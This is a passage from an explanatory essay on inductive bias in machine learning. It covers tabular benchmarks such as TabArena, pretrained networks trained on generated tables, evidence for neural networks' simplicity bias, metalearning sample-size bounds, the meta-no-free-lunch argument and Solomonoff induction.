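"Tuned and combined" means the user tries many settings and averages the best models. *Boosted trees* are decision trees added one at a time, each correcting the errors of those before it. Kumo Tabular-L's lead over LightGBM corresponds to winning about 96% of their direct comparisons.

However, Qu, Hudovernik and colleagues (2026), who developed the overall leader, report in *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular* that it won only 49% of its comparisons with its closest rival, LimiX-2. LimiX-2 is also closer to the best available result on the average dataset. The choice between them therefore depends on whether a user cares more about beating many rivals or about avoiding large losses.

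No single algorithm comes first on most datasets. In September 2026 the leader was a version of TabPFN-3.5 that uses extra computing time on each table. *TabPFN-3.5* (Jäger, Erickson and colleagues, 2026) reports that this version was the best entry on the equivalent of 13.6 of the 51 datasets, or 27%. *TabFM* (2026) reports that Google's TabFM, an earlier leader, won 65.7% of its comparisons with one strong rival and 79.8% with another. When Erickson and colleagues combined the predictions of all their algorithms, the combination beat each algorithm on its own, which suggests that the algorithms make partly different mistakes.

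If tasks were uniformly distributed, algorithms would differ only by luck, and their ranking on one set of problems would not predict their ranking on the next. Qu and colleagues report that Kumo Tabular-L came first on eight benchmarks, including collections of chemical spectra and biomedical measurements. On all six benchmarks that use Elo, its lead over the best outside entry was within statistical uncertainty. The evidence that the leading models beat ordinary boosted trees is much stronger than the evidence for the order among those models.

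Some of the people who run these benchmarks also build competing algorithms. Frank Hutter, for example, is a co-author of TabArena and a founder of Prior Labs, which develops TabPFN. Erickson and colleagues disclosed such interests and published their code and results, so others can check the rankings.

### Why trees used to beat neural networks on tables

In *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on typical tabular data?* (2022), Léo Grinsztajn, Edouard Oyallon and Gaël Varoquaux compared random forests and boosted trees with several neural networks on 45 datasets, mostly with about 10,000 training rows. The trees did better, even after the researchers had tried hundreds of settings for each algorithm. This ranking alone doesn't show what the trees assume, so the researchers then altered the datasets to find out which properties the trees depended on.

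Grinsztajn and his co-authors first examined irregular targets. In a table, a small change in one attribute can change the answer abruptly, for instance when a customer turns 18 or an income crosses a tax threshold. A decision tree can represent such a jump with a single split, while neural networks tend to learn smooth functions. The researchers smoothed the training labels, replacing each row's label with an average over similar rows. This made the trees markedly less accurate on unsmoothed test labels but hardly affected the networks. The networks had evidently not been learning the fine irregularities that smoothing removed.

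Many columns in these tables were also nearly useless. Boosted trees lost little accuracy when the researchers deleted the least important half of the columns. A tree can ignore a useless column by never splitting on it, but a standard neural network combines all the columns in its first step and has to learn from data which ones to suppress. Deleting useless columns narrowed the gap between the simplest networks and the trees, and adding columns of random numbers widened it.

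The most revealing experiment rotated the data. Suppose a table has columns for age and blood pressure, on comparable scales. Rotating them by 45 degrees replaces them with two new columns, one proportional to their sum and the other to their difference. This loses no information, because the rotation can be reversed. But the rule "over 60" now involves both new columns, and a tree has to approximate it with a staircase of small steps.

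Some neural networks learn equally well from rotated and unrotated data. When Grinsztajn and his co-authors randomly rotated all the datasets, these networks kept their accuracy, the trees lost much of theirs, and the ranking reversed. So the way the original data is divided into columns must itself carry useful information. People record age and blood pressure because each means something on its own, and trees benefit from that choice.

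This insensitivity to rotation also makes irrelevant columns more harmful. Andrew Ng proved in 2004 that, in the worst case, the number of examples such an algorithm needs grows at least in proportion to the number of irrelevant columns. The algorithm can't treat the original columns as special, so it has to consider every direction in which the relevant one might lie.

These experiments are stronger evidence than a list of wins that trees are aligned with the task distribution, because the trees lost their advantage when the researchers removed a property from the data. The result still depends on the datasets. Only 12 of the 47 datasets that Erickson and colleagues examined from this comparison met their standards for TabArena.

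Neural networks have since overtaken trees. By 2025, ordinary networks such as RealMLP equalled or beat boosted trees on TabArena when users tuned and combined them. The newest networks also address each of the three weaknesses. They encode each number with waves of several frequencies, which makes abrupt changes easier to represent. They process columns separately before combining them, so rotating the data would now affect them. Their artificial training tables include targets that depend on only a few columns, as well as targets generated by decision trees. Grinsztajn is now one of the developers of TabPFN-3.5.

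### A task distribution written as a program

TabPFN is a neural network trained on artificial tables and then applied to real ones. The program that generates the artificial tables encodes the designers' assumptions about learning problems. A user gives the network the labelled rows of a new table together with the rows to predict, and it outputs predictions immediately, without adjusting its weights further.

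Suppose a programmer generates millions of oatmeal tables from the earlier mixture of simple and random rules, with a 10% chance of a simple one. For each table, the network receives the labels of the first six bowls and estimates the probability that the seventh is tasty. Among tables where the first six are nasty, the seventh is tasty about 26% of the time. Predicting that frequency gives the lowest average log loss on those tables, so training moves the network towards it. The network learns to approximate the posterior probability without being programmed to apply Bayes' theorem.

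Real generators are far more elaborate. Qu and colleagues describe theirs in six steps:

1. The program chooses the size of the table, the types of column and other settings.
2. It draws a random diagram of causes and effects, and places the columns and the target in it. A column can be a cause or an effect of the target, and some causes stay hidden.
3. It sends random values through the diagram. Each item combines its causes using functions from eight families, which include small neural networks, decision trees and smooth random curves.
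4. It converts the results into numbers and categories, sometimes with measurement noise.
5. It adds common features of real tables, such as groups of related columns (in 30% of tables) and missing values (in about a quarter).
6. It tests whether a small set of decision trees can reliably predict the target better than a constant guess. If not, it discards the table and draws another.

The last step removes tables whose columns don't help predict the target, which builds the weak assumption into the program. Under a uniform distribution over labellings, nearly every table would fail this test. The program can produce as many samples as the network needs, though it doesn't give the probability of any particular target function. Kumo Tabular-L trained on about 138 million such tables and no real ones.

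Noah Hollmann, Samuel Müller and colleagues described the second version of TabPFN in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, published in *Nature* in 2025. They tested it on 29 classification datasets and 28 regression datasets, in which the target is a number. On classification, it did better in 2.8 seconds than a combination of the strongest earlier methods after four hours of tuning. It handled at most 10,000 rows and 500 columns. Erickson and colleagues, who included some of the same researchers, found that it also led by a large margin on the 33 TabArena datasets within those limits.

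Speed and accuracy alone don't show that the artificial tables were responsible, because the network's design could matter more. To separate the two, Cheng and colleagues kept the design of an existing network, TabICLv2, and changed only the generator. Their changes included using a wider range of functions and more varied class sizes, and removing a step that had distorted numerical targets and made them less smooth.

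On TabArena's 13 regression datasets, the new generator raised the network's rating by 228 points, enough to win about 79% of comparisons with the old version. On the 38 classification datasets, it added only 12 points, enough to win about 52%. The large gain on regression shows how much the assumed task distribution can matter when the rest of the algorithm stays the same. But Cheng and colleagues introduced several changes at once, so it isn't clear which one helped, and 13 datasets are a small sample.

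The gains also tend to appear on tables that resemble the artificial ones. Qu and colleagues trained their network first on tables of 1,024 rows, then of up to 10,240, and finally of up to 60,000. The network from the first stage performed about as well as the final one on real datasets with up to about 1,000 training rows, and the network from the second stage did so up to about 10,000.

The artificial tables don't have to resemble the real datasets in every respect. They had at most 100 columns, yet Kumo Tabular-L ranked first on the collection of chemical spectra, where the typical dataset has 1,836.

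### Where the written assumption fails

TabArena contains only tasks for which a random split into training and test rows is appropriate. *Beyond IID* (Purucker, Tschalzev and colleagues, 2026) added tasks for which a random split is inappropriate. In a *grouped* task, the test rows come from a source absent from the training set, such as a new hospital. In a *temporal* task, they come from a later period. The resulting benchmark, BeyondArena, has 142 datasets chosen from 1,128 candidates.

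In June 2026, researchers compared three pretrained networks with eight other algorithms. The pretrained networks won on small tables and random splits, and were competitive on temporal tasks with up to 100,000 training rows. They lost to tuned trees and ordinary neural networks on grouped tasks and larger tables. Several of the researchers worked for Prior Labs, so these losses went against their employer's interest.

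If a generator shuffles its rows and splits them at random, the network never sees a case from a new source. A hospital's identity can then be a useful clue, because the same hospital appears in both the labelled and the unlabelled rows, but relying on it is a mistake when the next patients come from another hospital. Unlike the problem in the no-free-lunch theorems, this one concerns which cases arrive as well as which target function labels them.

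Jäger and colleagues responded by changing the generator for TabPFN-3.5 to produce more tables with grouped data, many columns, or categorical variables with many possible values. The new network did better than its predecessor on every part of BeyondArena. Ordinary networks, when tuned and combined, still did better on grouped, temporal and very large datasets, but their lead on grouped and temporal tasks disappeared when the researchers left out tables with more than 100,000 rows. The researchers also gave TabPFN the group labels on some grouped tasks, a slight departure from the benchmark's usual rules.

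By October 2026, Kumo Tabular-L led BeyondArena overall, but its weakest results were on grouped tasks and on tables with more than 100,000 training rows. Qu and colleagues attribute both weaknesses to limits of their artificial tables. Its lead over LightGBM corresponded to winning about 83% of comparisons on BeyondArena, down from 96% on TabArena.

The filter for learnable tables may cause another failure. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that it can remove noisy problems with weak patterns, which are common in practice. Even the best predictions of which loan applicants will default may be only slightly better than guessing, and a network trained mostly on clearer problems could be too confident.

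### Networks that favour simple answers

Most algorithms have no generator that defines their assumptions, so researchers have to find those assumptions by experiment. Goldblum and colleagues applied convolutional networks, which detect local patterns in images, to tables of data on topics such as airline delays and clicks on advertisements. They turned each row into a small image with one attribute per pixel. Neighbouring pixels had no meaningful relation to each other, so the networks' suitability for images did not help.

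The networks nevertheless predicted well. Goldblum and colleagues explain this with a bound on how much worse a rule can do on new cases than on its training cases. If a rule has a description of K bits, and the n training examples are independent draws from the same source as the new cases, then with probability at least 1 − δ

error on new cases ≤ training error + √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

For example, with 50,000 training examples, a description of 2,000 bits and δ = 0.01, the difference is at most about 12 percentage points. A description of 20,000 bits would raise that limit to 37 points. The trained networks had short enough descriptions for the bound to account for most of their success. Unlike the no-free-lunch theorems, the bound covers all new draws, including repeats of training cases.

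This explains how a network designed for images can do well on tables, but not which algorithm will do best. Boosted trees can also find rules with short descriptions, and a preference that many algorithms share can't explain why one of them beats the others.

Goldblum and colleagues also tested GPT-3, a language model. They generated number sequences from short formulas using addition, multiplication and whole-number division. For instance, the formula (2 + i) × i gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. The probability that GPT-3 assigned to a sequence fell roughly exponentially with the length of its shortest formula, much as in Solomonoff induction. Larger versions of the model favoured simple sequences more strongly. But OpenAI had trained GPT-3 on a large amount of human writing, so the model may have learned this preference from its training data.

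To check, the researchers had GPT-2, an older model, generate binary sequences of 100 symbols with random weights. For each sequence, they measured the length of the shortest pattern that generates it by repetition. Sequences of coin tosses average 98.36 on this measure. Untrained models averaged about 98.0, and trained models averaged between 46 and 61.

With 100,000 sequences from each model, the small difference between coin tosses and untrained models is clearly not due to chance. But training the smallest model moved its average about 100 times as far from the coin-toss average as its design alone had. So in language models, most of this preference for simplicity came from data. The measure captures only one kind of simplicity, repetition.

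The best network can also depend on how much data there is. GoogLeNet, a fairly small image network, reached 75.2% accuracy on CIFAR-100, against 48.1% for the much larger ViT-B/16. On ImageNet, a far bigger collection of photographs, ViT-B/16 did better, with 81.1% against 69.8%. Goldblum and colleagues combined the two networks' predictions, with a penalty for relying on the larger one. The combination scored 72.0% on CIFAR-100 and 81.1% on ImageNet, so a mild preference for the smaller, simpler network was enough to come close to the better network on CIFAR-100 and match it on ImageNet.

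### Weakening the preference

Chris Mingard, Ard Louis and colleagues tested the role of simplicity more directly in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (*Nature Communications*, 2025). They used networks with seven yes/no inputs, which give 128 possible cases and about 3 × 10³⁸ possible target functions.

The researchers gave a network random weights, recorded which function it computed, and repeated this many times. Simple functions turned up far more often than complex ones. The researchers could weaken this bias by drawing the initial weights from a wider range. This puts the network in a chaotic regime, where a small change in the input can completely change the output.

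They then trained networks on some of the cases and tested them on the rest. Networks with the usual range of weights predicted simple target functions well and complex ones badly. Networks in the chaotic regime did much worse on the simple functions, although they could still fit the training cases. The researchers also combined how often untrained networks produced each function with the probability that the function fits the data. They used this to predict accurately which functions the trained networks would find, which suggests that much of the bias was present before training.

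Mingard and colleagues conclude that the preference must be strong enough to offset the huge number of complex functions. A rough calculation shows why. Suppose the number of functions doubles with each extra bit of complexity K, up to 128 bits, and an untrained network produces a given function with probability proportional to 2^(−aK), where a measures the strength of the preference. Suppose also that the true function has 20 bits of complexity and the training set contains 64 of the 128 cases. A complex function then has a chance of about 2⁻⁶⁴ of fitting all 64 labels by luck.

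If a = 1, the true function has a weight of 2⁻²⁰, and all the wrong functions that fit the data have a combined weight of only about 2⁻⁵⁷, so the network will almost certainly find the true one. If a = 0.5, the true function's weight is 2⁻¹⁰, but the wrong ones have a combined weight of about 3.4. The odds against the true function are then about 3,500 to 1, and most of the alternatives predict the unseen cases no better than chance. The network is still more likely to find any given simple function than any given complex one, but there are so many complex ones that their combined weight is much larger than the true function's. In this example, a has to exceed about 0.6 for the preference to be useful.

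The experiment varied the strength of the learner's preference for simplicity and the complexity of the target function. Strengthening the preference helped when the target was simple, but predictions were still poor for complex targets even with the strong preference. Benchmarks of real datasets can't test this as cleanly, because nobody can set the complexity of a real target function.

### Did anyone show the match beforehand?

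An algorithm's wins are not separate evidence that its bias suits the problems, so it matters whether researchers have shown in some other way that it does.

Researchers had been using boosted trees successfully on tables for about two decades when Grinsztajn and his co-authors explained why the trees had an advantage. Their experiments provide evidence about the problems that is separate from this record of success, though they used datasets on which trees were already winning. The later success of networks that treat columns separately fits their explanation, but those networks differ from older ones in so many ways that comparing them is hardly a controlled test.

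TabPFN and its successors come closer to a prediction made in advance. Their designers fix the generator before anyone runs the network on a new real table, and the generator's assumptions can fail, as they did on grouped tasks. However, designers revise the generator after seeing benchmark results, and Qu and colleagues used TabArena datasets to measure the effect of their design changes. Over several versions, information about those datasets can influence the design even though the network never trains on them. A high score on the same benchmark then partly results from learning from past problems.

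Results on unfamiliar kinds of data are more convincing. On the chemical spectra, for example, Kumo Tabular-L beat RamanPFN, a network built specifically for such spectra, even though RamanPFN's developers had worked with an earlier version of the benchmark that contained 52 of the current 61 datasets. General assumptions about tables were more useful there than an attempt to tailor a network to spectra.

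Researchers measured neural networks' preference for simplicity independently, in networks that had not yet received any data. The evidence that real labels are simple in the same sense is less independent. Goldblum and colleagues compressed the labels with trained neural networks, which works only if the networks predict the labels well. The compression therefore can't separately explain why neural networks predict them.

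Particle physicists know much about their data before they train a learning algorithm. Grosso, Mikuni and Heinrich (2026) describe in *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* how physicists use established theories to simulate particle collisions and their detectors' responses, then train algorithms on the results. They warn that an inaccurate simulation can still bias the whole analysis. But physicists can test the underlying theories without relying on the algorithm's success. No comparable theory describes the tables that hospitals, banks and factories will produce, so the designers of a general-purpose generator have to rely mainly on experience with tables already collected.

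## Can past problems show which algorithm to use next?

Designers can learn from past problems even without a theory of where those problems come from. Metalearning is a systematic way to do this. If it succeeds, even people who start out knowing nothing about the task distribution could come to satisfy the strong assumption through experience.

Giraud-Carrier compared machine-learning researchers to the shoemaker whose children go without shoes, because they recommend learning from data to everyone else but choose their algorithms based on hunches, anecdotes and personal experience. He wanted them to apply their methods to the records of their own work.

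### The ultimate learning algorithm

Given a training set, a learning algorithm produces a model that assigns probabilities to the possible labels of each case. Giraud-Carrier defines an *ultimate learning algorithm* as one whose models come at least as close, on average, to the task distribution as any other models do:

E[δ(p\*, pΩ)] ≤ E[δ(p′, pΩ)] for every other model.

Here pΩ is the task distribution, p\* and p′ are the probabilities from the ultimate algorithm's model and the other model, and δ is a distance measure. The average is over all target functions, with the split between training and unseen cases held fixed.

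Taken literally, the formula compares different kinds of thing, because pΩ assigns probabilities to whole functions and p\* assigns them to labels. The natural fix is to work out what pΩ implies about each unseen label. In the earlier oatmeal example, the posterior was 0.7 for two nasty bowls and 0.1 for each of the other three possibilities. Bowl 7 is therefore nasty with probability 0.7 + 0.1 = 0.8, and an ultimate learning algorithm would output 0.8. On this reading, an ultimate learning algorithm is Bayesian prediction with the true task distribution as the prior, so nobody can write it down without knowing that distribution.

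One approach is to design an algorithm by hand for the tasks one cares about. Giraud-Carrier objects that this assumes exactly those tasks are likely to arise. He also considers the work laborious and a poor fit with the philosophy of machine learning. Metalearning instead estimates pΩ from earlier problems. This assumes that someone can collect enough results on such problems, which he considers much more natural. However, even a large collection of results isn't enough if later problems are of a different kind.

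In practice, a metalearner describes each earlier problem with a few measurements, such as the number of columns, the number of classes and how strongly the columns correlate with the label. It also records which algorithm did best. These records are the training examples for a second learning problem, which is to predict the best algorithm from the measurements. The metalearner doesn't estimate the probability of every target function.

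Each record takes a lot of computing, because someone has to run every candidate algorithm on a whole problem. Giraud-Carrier also noted that few real tasks are accessible and well documented. Researchers can add artificial problems, which TabPFN later used on a huge scale, but he preferred to add real ones as they arise. The metalearner then extends to a new area only when tasks from that area turn up.

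### Cross-validation and the last two bowls

Cross-validation uses data from the current problem to choose an algorithm, so it may seem to make evidence from past problems unnecessary. Suppose the eater with six nasty bowls is choosing between two algorithms. The majority learner predicts the more common training label for every unseen bowl, and the minority learner predicts the opposite label.

To cross-validate, the eater hides one of the six bowls and trains both learners on the other five. The majority learner correctly predicts that the hidden bowl is nasty, while the minority learner wrongly predicts that it is tasty. The same happens whichever bowl is hidden, so the majority learner makes no mistakes in six tests and the minority learner makes six. Cross-validation therefore keeps the majority learner, which predicts that bowls 7 and 8 are nasty. Anti-cross-validation keeps the minority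 learner, which predicts that both are tasty.

Four target functions still fit the data, and the six training labels are the same under all of them, so cross-validation selects the same algorithm in all four cases. Averaged over the four functions, that algorithm's error on the other two bowls is 1/2. Any other predictions for those bowls would have the same average error, including those of the algorithm that anti-cross-validation selects. Splitting the training bowls differently for validation wouldn't help, because the scores can depend only on labels the eater already has.

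Giraud-Carrier's conclusion that cross-validation cannot generalise, and so cannot produce an ultimate learning algorithm, is too strong because the argument gives the four functions equal weight. If there is a one-in-ten chance of a simple rule, as in the earlier mixture, cross-validation's choice has an expected error of about 0.26 and anti-cross-validation's about 0.74. Cross-validation is itself biased towards whatever has worked on the hidden part of the training set, and the task distribution determines whether that bias helps.

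A more practical worry is that a user who compares many candidates will pick one that was merely lucky. Goldblum and colleagues calculated how serious this is for someone who chooses among 100 million models by their scores on 20,000 held-out cases. The chance that any one model's score is far too good falls exponentially with the number of cases, so it stays small even when multiplied by 100 million. They conclude that, with a probability above 99%, the gap between the winner's error on the held-out cases and its error on new ones is less than 3.4 percentage points. The bound they use actually gives a slightly better figure:

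√((ln 100,000,000 + ln 100) / 40,000) ≈ 0.024, or 2.4 points.

They use the same reasoning to explain why the best models for CIFAR and ImageNet kept nearly the same ranking when other researchers tested them on new images.

This calculation is compatible with the no-free-lunch theorem because it limits only the gap between the errors on held-out and new cases, not the errors themselves. Suppose the labels were coin tosses and the 100 million models made independent random predictions. The best model on the held-out cases would be wrong on about 48% of them and on 50% of new ones, so the gap would be only two points but the model would be useless. Cross-validation is an efficient way to find the best of many candidates, but it can't ensure that any of them is good.

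### How many problems does a metalearner need?

Cross-validation uses data from only one problem. Baxter (2011; first published 2000), in *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning*, analysed what a learner can gain from data on many problems. One of his examples is face recognition, where recognising each person is a separate problem. He assumes that every problem is drawn independently from one fixed but unknown distribution Q, which he calls the environment and which serves as the task distribution.

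The user supplies a family of *hypothesis spaces*, each of which is a set of rules. The learner receives n problems with m examples each, then chooses which space to search when the next problem arrives. A small space needs fewer examples, but it may not contain a good rule.

For each set, the learner finds the rule that best fits each of the n training sets and averages the errors of these rules. Baxter proved that if n and m are large enough, this average is a reliable guide to new problems. With probability at least 1 − δ, the best rules in the set have an average error on problems from Q that is at most ε higher. The number of problems has to satisfy

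n ≥ (256/ε²) × ln(8C/δ),

where C measures the size of the family and, for a finite family, is at most the number of sets in it. With 1,000 sets, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, this comes to about 348,000 problems. The bound has to cover the worst possible environment, so it may greatly overstate what a learner needs in practice.

Maurer (2005), in *Algorithmic Stability and Meta-Learning*, gives a much smaller number for the simpler task of choosing among K algorithms. Suppose a user scores each algorithm on each past problem by training it on all the examples but one, testing it on that one, and repeating this for every example. With probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen algorithm's expected error on a new problem exceeds its average score by at most

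√((ln K + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

(Strictly, this is its error when it trains on one fewer example.) For 1,000 algorithms and the same values of ε and δ, 576 problems are enough.

With TabArena's 16 algorithms and 51 datasets, the formula allows a gap of 24 percentage points at 95% confidence. Reducing the gap to 2 points would take about 7,200 datasets. TabArena found only 1,053 to examine and selected its 51 by hand, so they aren't independent draws from the problems that users will meet. Comparing two algorithms directly on the same datasets can be more informative than this bound, but it also assumes that the datasets are independent draws from those problems.

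Problems can also share part of the work of learning. Baxter considers a neural network that converts each case into k features, which a simple formula then combines into a prediction. All the problems share the network's W weights, and each problem has its own formula with about k numbers. The number of examples needed per problem then grows in proportion to

k + W/n.

If k is 10 and W is 10,000, this quantity is 10,010 for a single problem, 110 for each of 100 problems and 11 for each of 10,000. Once the learner has found good features, the number of examples it needs for a new problem is proportional to k alone. Baxter and Peter Bartlett trained a program on 400 Japanese characters to measure how similar two images are. They then used that measure, unchanged, to learn 2,600 other characters.

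These guarantees concern the average error over the environment. If that average is 5%, as many as one problem in ten could still have an error of 50%. Maurer therefore describes metalearning as only a partial escape from the no-free-lunch theorem.

The user also has to choose the family of hypothesis spaces, a choice Baxter calls the *hyper-bias*. If the only set in the family contains all possible rules, the learner can't narrow its search. If no set contains good rules for most of the problems, more experience won't help. Baxter argues that this choice is often far easier than choosing a bias directly. For instance, a user who doesn't know which features matter in images of faces can still suppose that some do and provide a network flexible enough to find them.

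Baxter's theorem holds for every Q, including the uniform distribution, so it doesn't require the weak assumption. In a uniform environment, no small set of rules would fit the learner's training sets well, and there would be no reason to expect a better fit on the next problem. A learner can therefore determine from experience whether its environment is orderly, if past and future problems are drawn independently from the same distribution.

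### One favourite or a different choice each time?

A user who knows how algorithms perform across an environment can either use the one with the best average for every problem or choose an algorithm for each problem. Liu and Guyon compared four strategies (Random, Mean, Greedy and Optimal) for an adviser with perfect knowledge of the environment, and worked out when each is the best possible. They measured the complexity of metalearning by the size of the smallest group of algorithms that complement one another.

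Choosing between two algorithms for each problem can reduce the average error if they do well on different problems. Suppose algorithm A has an error of 10% and algorithm B an error of 40% on 60% of problems, and the figures are reversed on the other 40%. Always using A gives an average error of 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 22%, and always using B gives 28%. An adviser who can identify the type of every problem can pick the better algorithm each time, which gives an average error of 10%.

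An adviser who identifies each type correctly 80% of the time achieves 16%. At 60% accuracy, following the advice is no better than always using A, and below 60% it is worse. If A were better on both types, advice could not improve on always using A.

With real algorithms too, an adviser can add less when the general-purpose algorithm is better. On TabArena, switching to the best entry for each dataset would have improved results far less for a user of LimiX-2 than for a user of tuned LightGBM.

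### A no-free-lunch result for metalearning

Giraud-Carrier rejected cross-validation because several target functions fit the same training set. The same argument applies to metalearning, because several futures fit the same series of past problems. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) formalize this as the *meta-no-free-lunch* corollary in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*.

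They generously assume that the learner finds out the entire target function of every past problem. Suppose four kitchens each have a rule for which of eight kinds of oatmeal are tasty, and the eater knows the complete rules of the first two. The third and fourth kitchens could each have any of 256 rules, so there are 256 × 256 = 65,536 ways to continue the series. Each possible rule for the third kitchen appears in exactly 256 of them. If all continuations have equal weight, knowing the first two kitchens' rules doesn't help the eater predict the third's.

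The general proof treats a series of problems as a single problem. Suppose there are N problems, each with n possible cases and k possible labels, so that every problem has one of kⁿ target functions. If we number these functions, the whole series is one large function that assigns a number to each position from 1 to N. The first m positions are its training set and the rest are its unseen cases. By the ordinary counting argument, k^((N−m)n) series fit the first m problems, and each of the kⁿ possible functions comes next in exactly k^((N−m−1)n) of them.

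People often suppose that evolution gave us our biases, so Ebtekar and colleagues ask whether natural selection could have produced a useful bias from nothing. They imagine an infinite population of creatures, each born with a fixed function that takes any whole number from 0 to 18 and returns a number in the same range. Each day, the creatures are given one number, and only those whose function returns that same number survive. The first three numbers are 4, 8 and 11.

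If the original population contains all possible functions in equal shares, the survivors all answer correctly on those three numbers. But on any other number, their answers are still spread evenly over the 19 possibilities. If the number on the fourth day is new, only one in 19 survives, the same proportion as on the first day, so the creatures that passed the first three tests are no better at the fourth.

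The result changes if the original population is uneven. Suppose one creature in a thousand always repeats the number it receives, and the rest have random functions. After three days, the repeaters make up about 87% of the survivors, about 88% of whom survive the fourth day. Selection greatly strengthened the initial bias. Ebtekar and colleagues think that real evolution began with such a bias, because molecules form simple computing mechanisms more readily than complicated ones.

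They conclude that past experience cannot ultimately justify an inductive bias. They apply this to the argument of Goldblum and colleagues, whose case for a shared preference for simplicity rests on results with existing datasets. Their own solution starts from a bias towards short programs.

Baxter assumes that past and future problems come from the same unknown distribution, so past problems are evidence about future ones. This assumption does not hold under the corollary, which gives every series of problems equal probability. That amounts to drawing each problem independently from the uniform distribution. Baxter's theorem still holds, but the learner has nothing to find out about the distribution because it is known in advance.

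A learner who is unsure about the distribution can learn from past problems. Suppose an eater thinks there is a 50% chance that all kitchens use one of the eight simple rules and a 50% chance that they choose at random among all 256. The first kitchen uses a simple rule. This was certain under the first hypothesis and had a probability of 1/32 under the second, so the odds in favour of the first hypothesis are now 32 to 1. After three such kitchens, they are 32,768 to 1. An eater who was certain of the uniform distribution would still give the fourth kitchen only a 1/32 chance of using a simple rule.

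But the first eater assumed the 50% rather than learning it from any kitchen. The eater also left out other possibilities, such as that the first three kitchens use simple rules and all later ones choose at random. Three simple kitchens fit this hypothesis just as well as the hypothesis that all kitchens are simple, so they can't change the odds between the two. Baxter excludes such a switch by assuming one distribution throughout. This assumption may well be true, but the first three kitchens are no evidence for it. Metalearning can therefore replace detailed knowledge of the task distribution with a weaker assumption about its stability, but it still needs some assumption.

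### When new problems differ from old ones

The source of problems often changes, and a small change can reverse a ranking. Suppose algorithm A's average error is 5 percentage points lower than B's on the old problems. If a new kind of problem appears on which A is always wrong and B is always right, A loses its lead once the new kind makes up about 4.8% of the total. This is the worst case, but results on the old problems can't rule it out.

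Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, studied a related difficulty within a single problem, where the new cases lie outside the range of the training data. Suppose two rules nearly agree within that range, with a typical difference of ε, and a user has n measurements with random noise of size σ. The researchers proved that no way of choosing between the rules from these data can be sure to pick the true one with a probability above

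Φ(√n × ε / 2σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The limit applies to cross-validation too. If ε is a hundredth of σ, it is 52% for 100 measurements and 69% for 10,000. With a million measurements it is practically 100%, so the theorem no longer rules out a reliable choice. Yet the two rules may differ enormously outside the range.

Cross-validation can also choose wrongly when there is little noise. In one experiment, the true rule was a sine wave, and the training data covered a single cycle. The candidates included wave-shaped features and polynomials, which can follow the wave closely for one cycle but diverge from it beyond that range. Cross-validation chose the wave in 81.3% of 300 trials and a polynomial in the rest. When the researchers instead scored the candidates on data from just outside the training range, they chose the wave every time.

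In another experiment, a network learned to tell tumours from normal tissue in microscope images of lymph nodes from three hospitals. On images from those hospitals, it scored a random tumour sample above a random normal one 99.8% of the time. This fell to 75.4% on images from another hospital, which stained its samples differently. Converting all the images to one standard staining raised it to 98.4%. The near-perfect score on the first three hospitals did not show that the network needed this correction. The correction came from knowledge of how stains absorb light.

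These experiments changed the cases but not the task distribution. A metalearner that predicts the best algorithm from a description of the problem faces the same difficulty with whole problems, because a new problem can lie outside the range of past descriptions. Suppose algorithm A has beaten algorithm B on every past table, and none had more than 10,000 rows. A could stay ahead on larger tables, or B could overtake it at 50,000 rows. Cross-validation over the past tables can't distinguish these possibilities, because all of those tables are small. Such a reversal is realistic, since the pretrained networks that beat tuned trees on small tables in June 2026 lost to them on larger ones.

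As with the sine wave, a user can choose an algorithm using the smaller or older problems and test the choice on the largest or most recent ones. This can reveal a gradual change, but it requires some problems from just beyond the old range, which a hospital doesn't have when it receives its first samples with an unfamiliar stain.

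## Can a preference for simplicity serve as the general assumption?

A metalearner needs a starting assumption, and the best-known candidate is a preference for simplicity. Solomonoff induction, a prediction method Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964, gives more weight to patterns that short computer programs can generate. If one distribution weighted this way worked for every structured problem, practitioners could satisfy the strong assumption without studying where their problems come from.

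### How Solomonoff induction works

Solomonoff induction predicts a sequence of 0s and 1s one symbol at a time, and it receives the correct symbol after each prediction. The symbols could be the labels of a series of cases. The method has four steps:

1. Choose a general-purpose programming language in which every program is a string of 0s and 1s.
2. Give each program of k bits a weight of 2⁻ᵏ, the probability of producing it by tossing a fair coin k times.
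3. Add up the weights of all programs whose output begins with the symbols seen so far. For a sequence x, this sum is M(x).
4. Predict that the next symbol is 1 with probability M(x1)/M(x), where x1 is x followed by a 1.

Suppose a toy language has four kinds of program. The program 00 prints 0s forever, 01 prints 1s forever, and 10 alternates 0s and 1s, starting with 0. The fourth kind starts with 11 and copies the rest of its bits to the output. For the sequence 000, the program 00 contributes a weight of 1/4. The copying programs contribute 1/4 × 1/8 = 1/32, because their next three bits must be 000. The total is 9/32. The total for 0000 is 1/4 + 1/64 = 17/64. After 000, the next symbol is therefore 0 with probability (17/64)/(9/32) = 17/18, or about 94%.

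A general-purpose language can also express every computable prediction method. As *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (2011) explains, such a language can imitate any other machine after reading a suitable prefix. If the prefix for some predictor has k bits, a fraction 2⁻ᵏ of all coin-toss inputs begin with it, so M(x) is at least 2⁻ᵏ times the probability that this predictor gives to x. By the log-loss bound for approximate distributions, Solomonoff induction's total log loss on any sequence, however long, is at most k bits more than the predictor's.

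The same reasoning applies to task distributions. If a k-bit program computes the true distribution, Solomonoff's distribution gives every outcome at least 2⁻ᵏ times its true probability. This makes it a useful approximation to an unknown distribution if k is small compared with the amount of data.

Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, distinguishes two claims that people make for such a method. The first is that the method's predictions almost certainly converge to the true probabilities, on the assumption that a computable process generates the data. The second, which requires no assumption about the world, is that no computable predictor does better by more than a constant, whatever the data are.

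### Why nobody can run it

Nobody can calculate M(x) exactly, because some programs run forever without printing another symbol and no general procedure can identify them all. Running the programs for longer gives estimates of M(x) that never fall, but a prediction is a ratio of two such estimates, so it can rise or fall. The predictions are computable only in the limit, which means that the estimates converge but nobody can tell how close they are to their final values.

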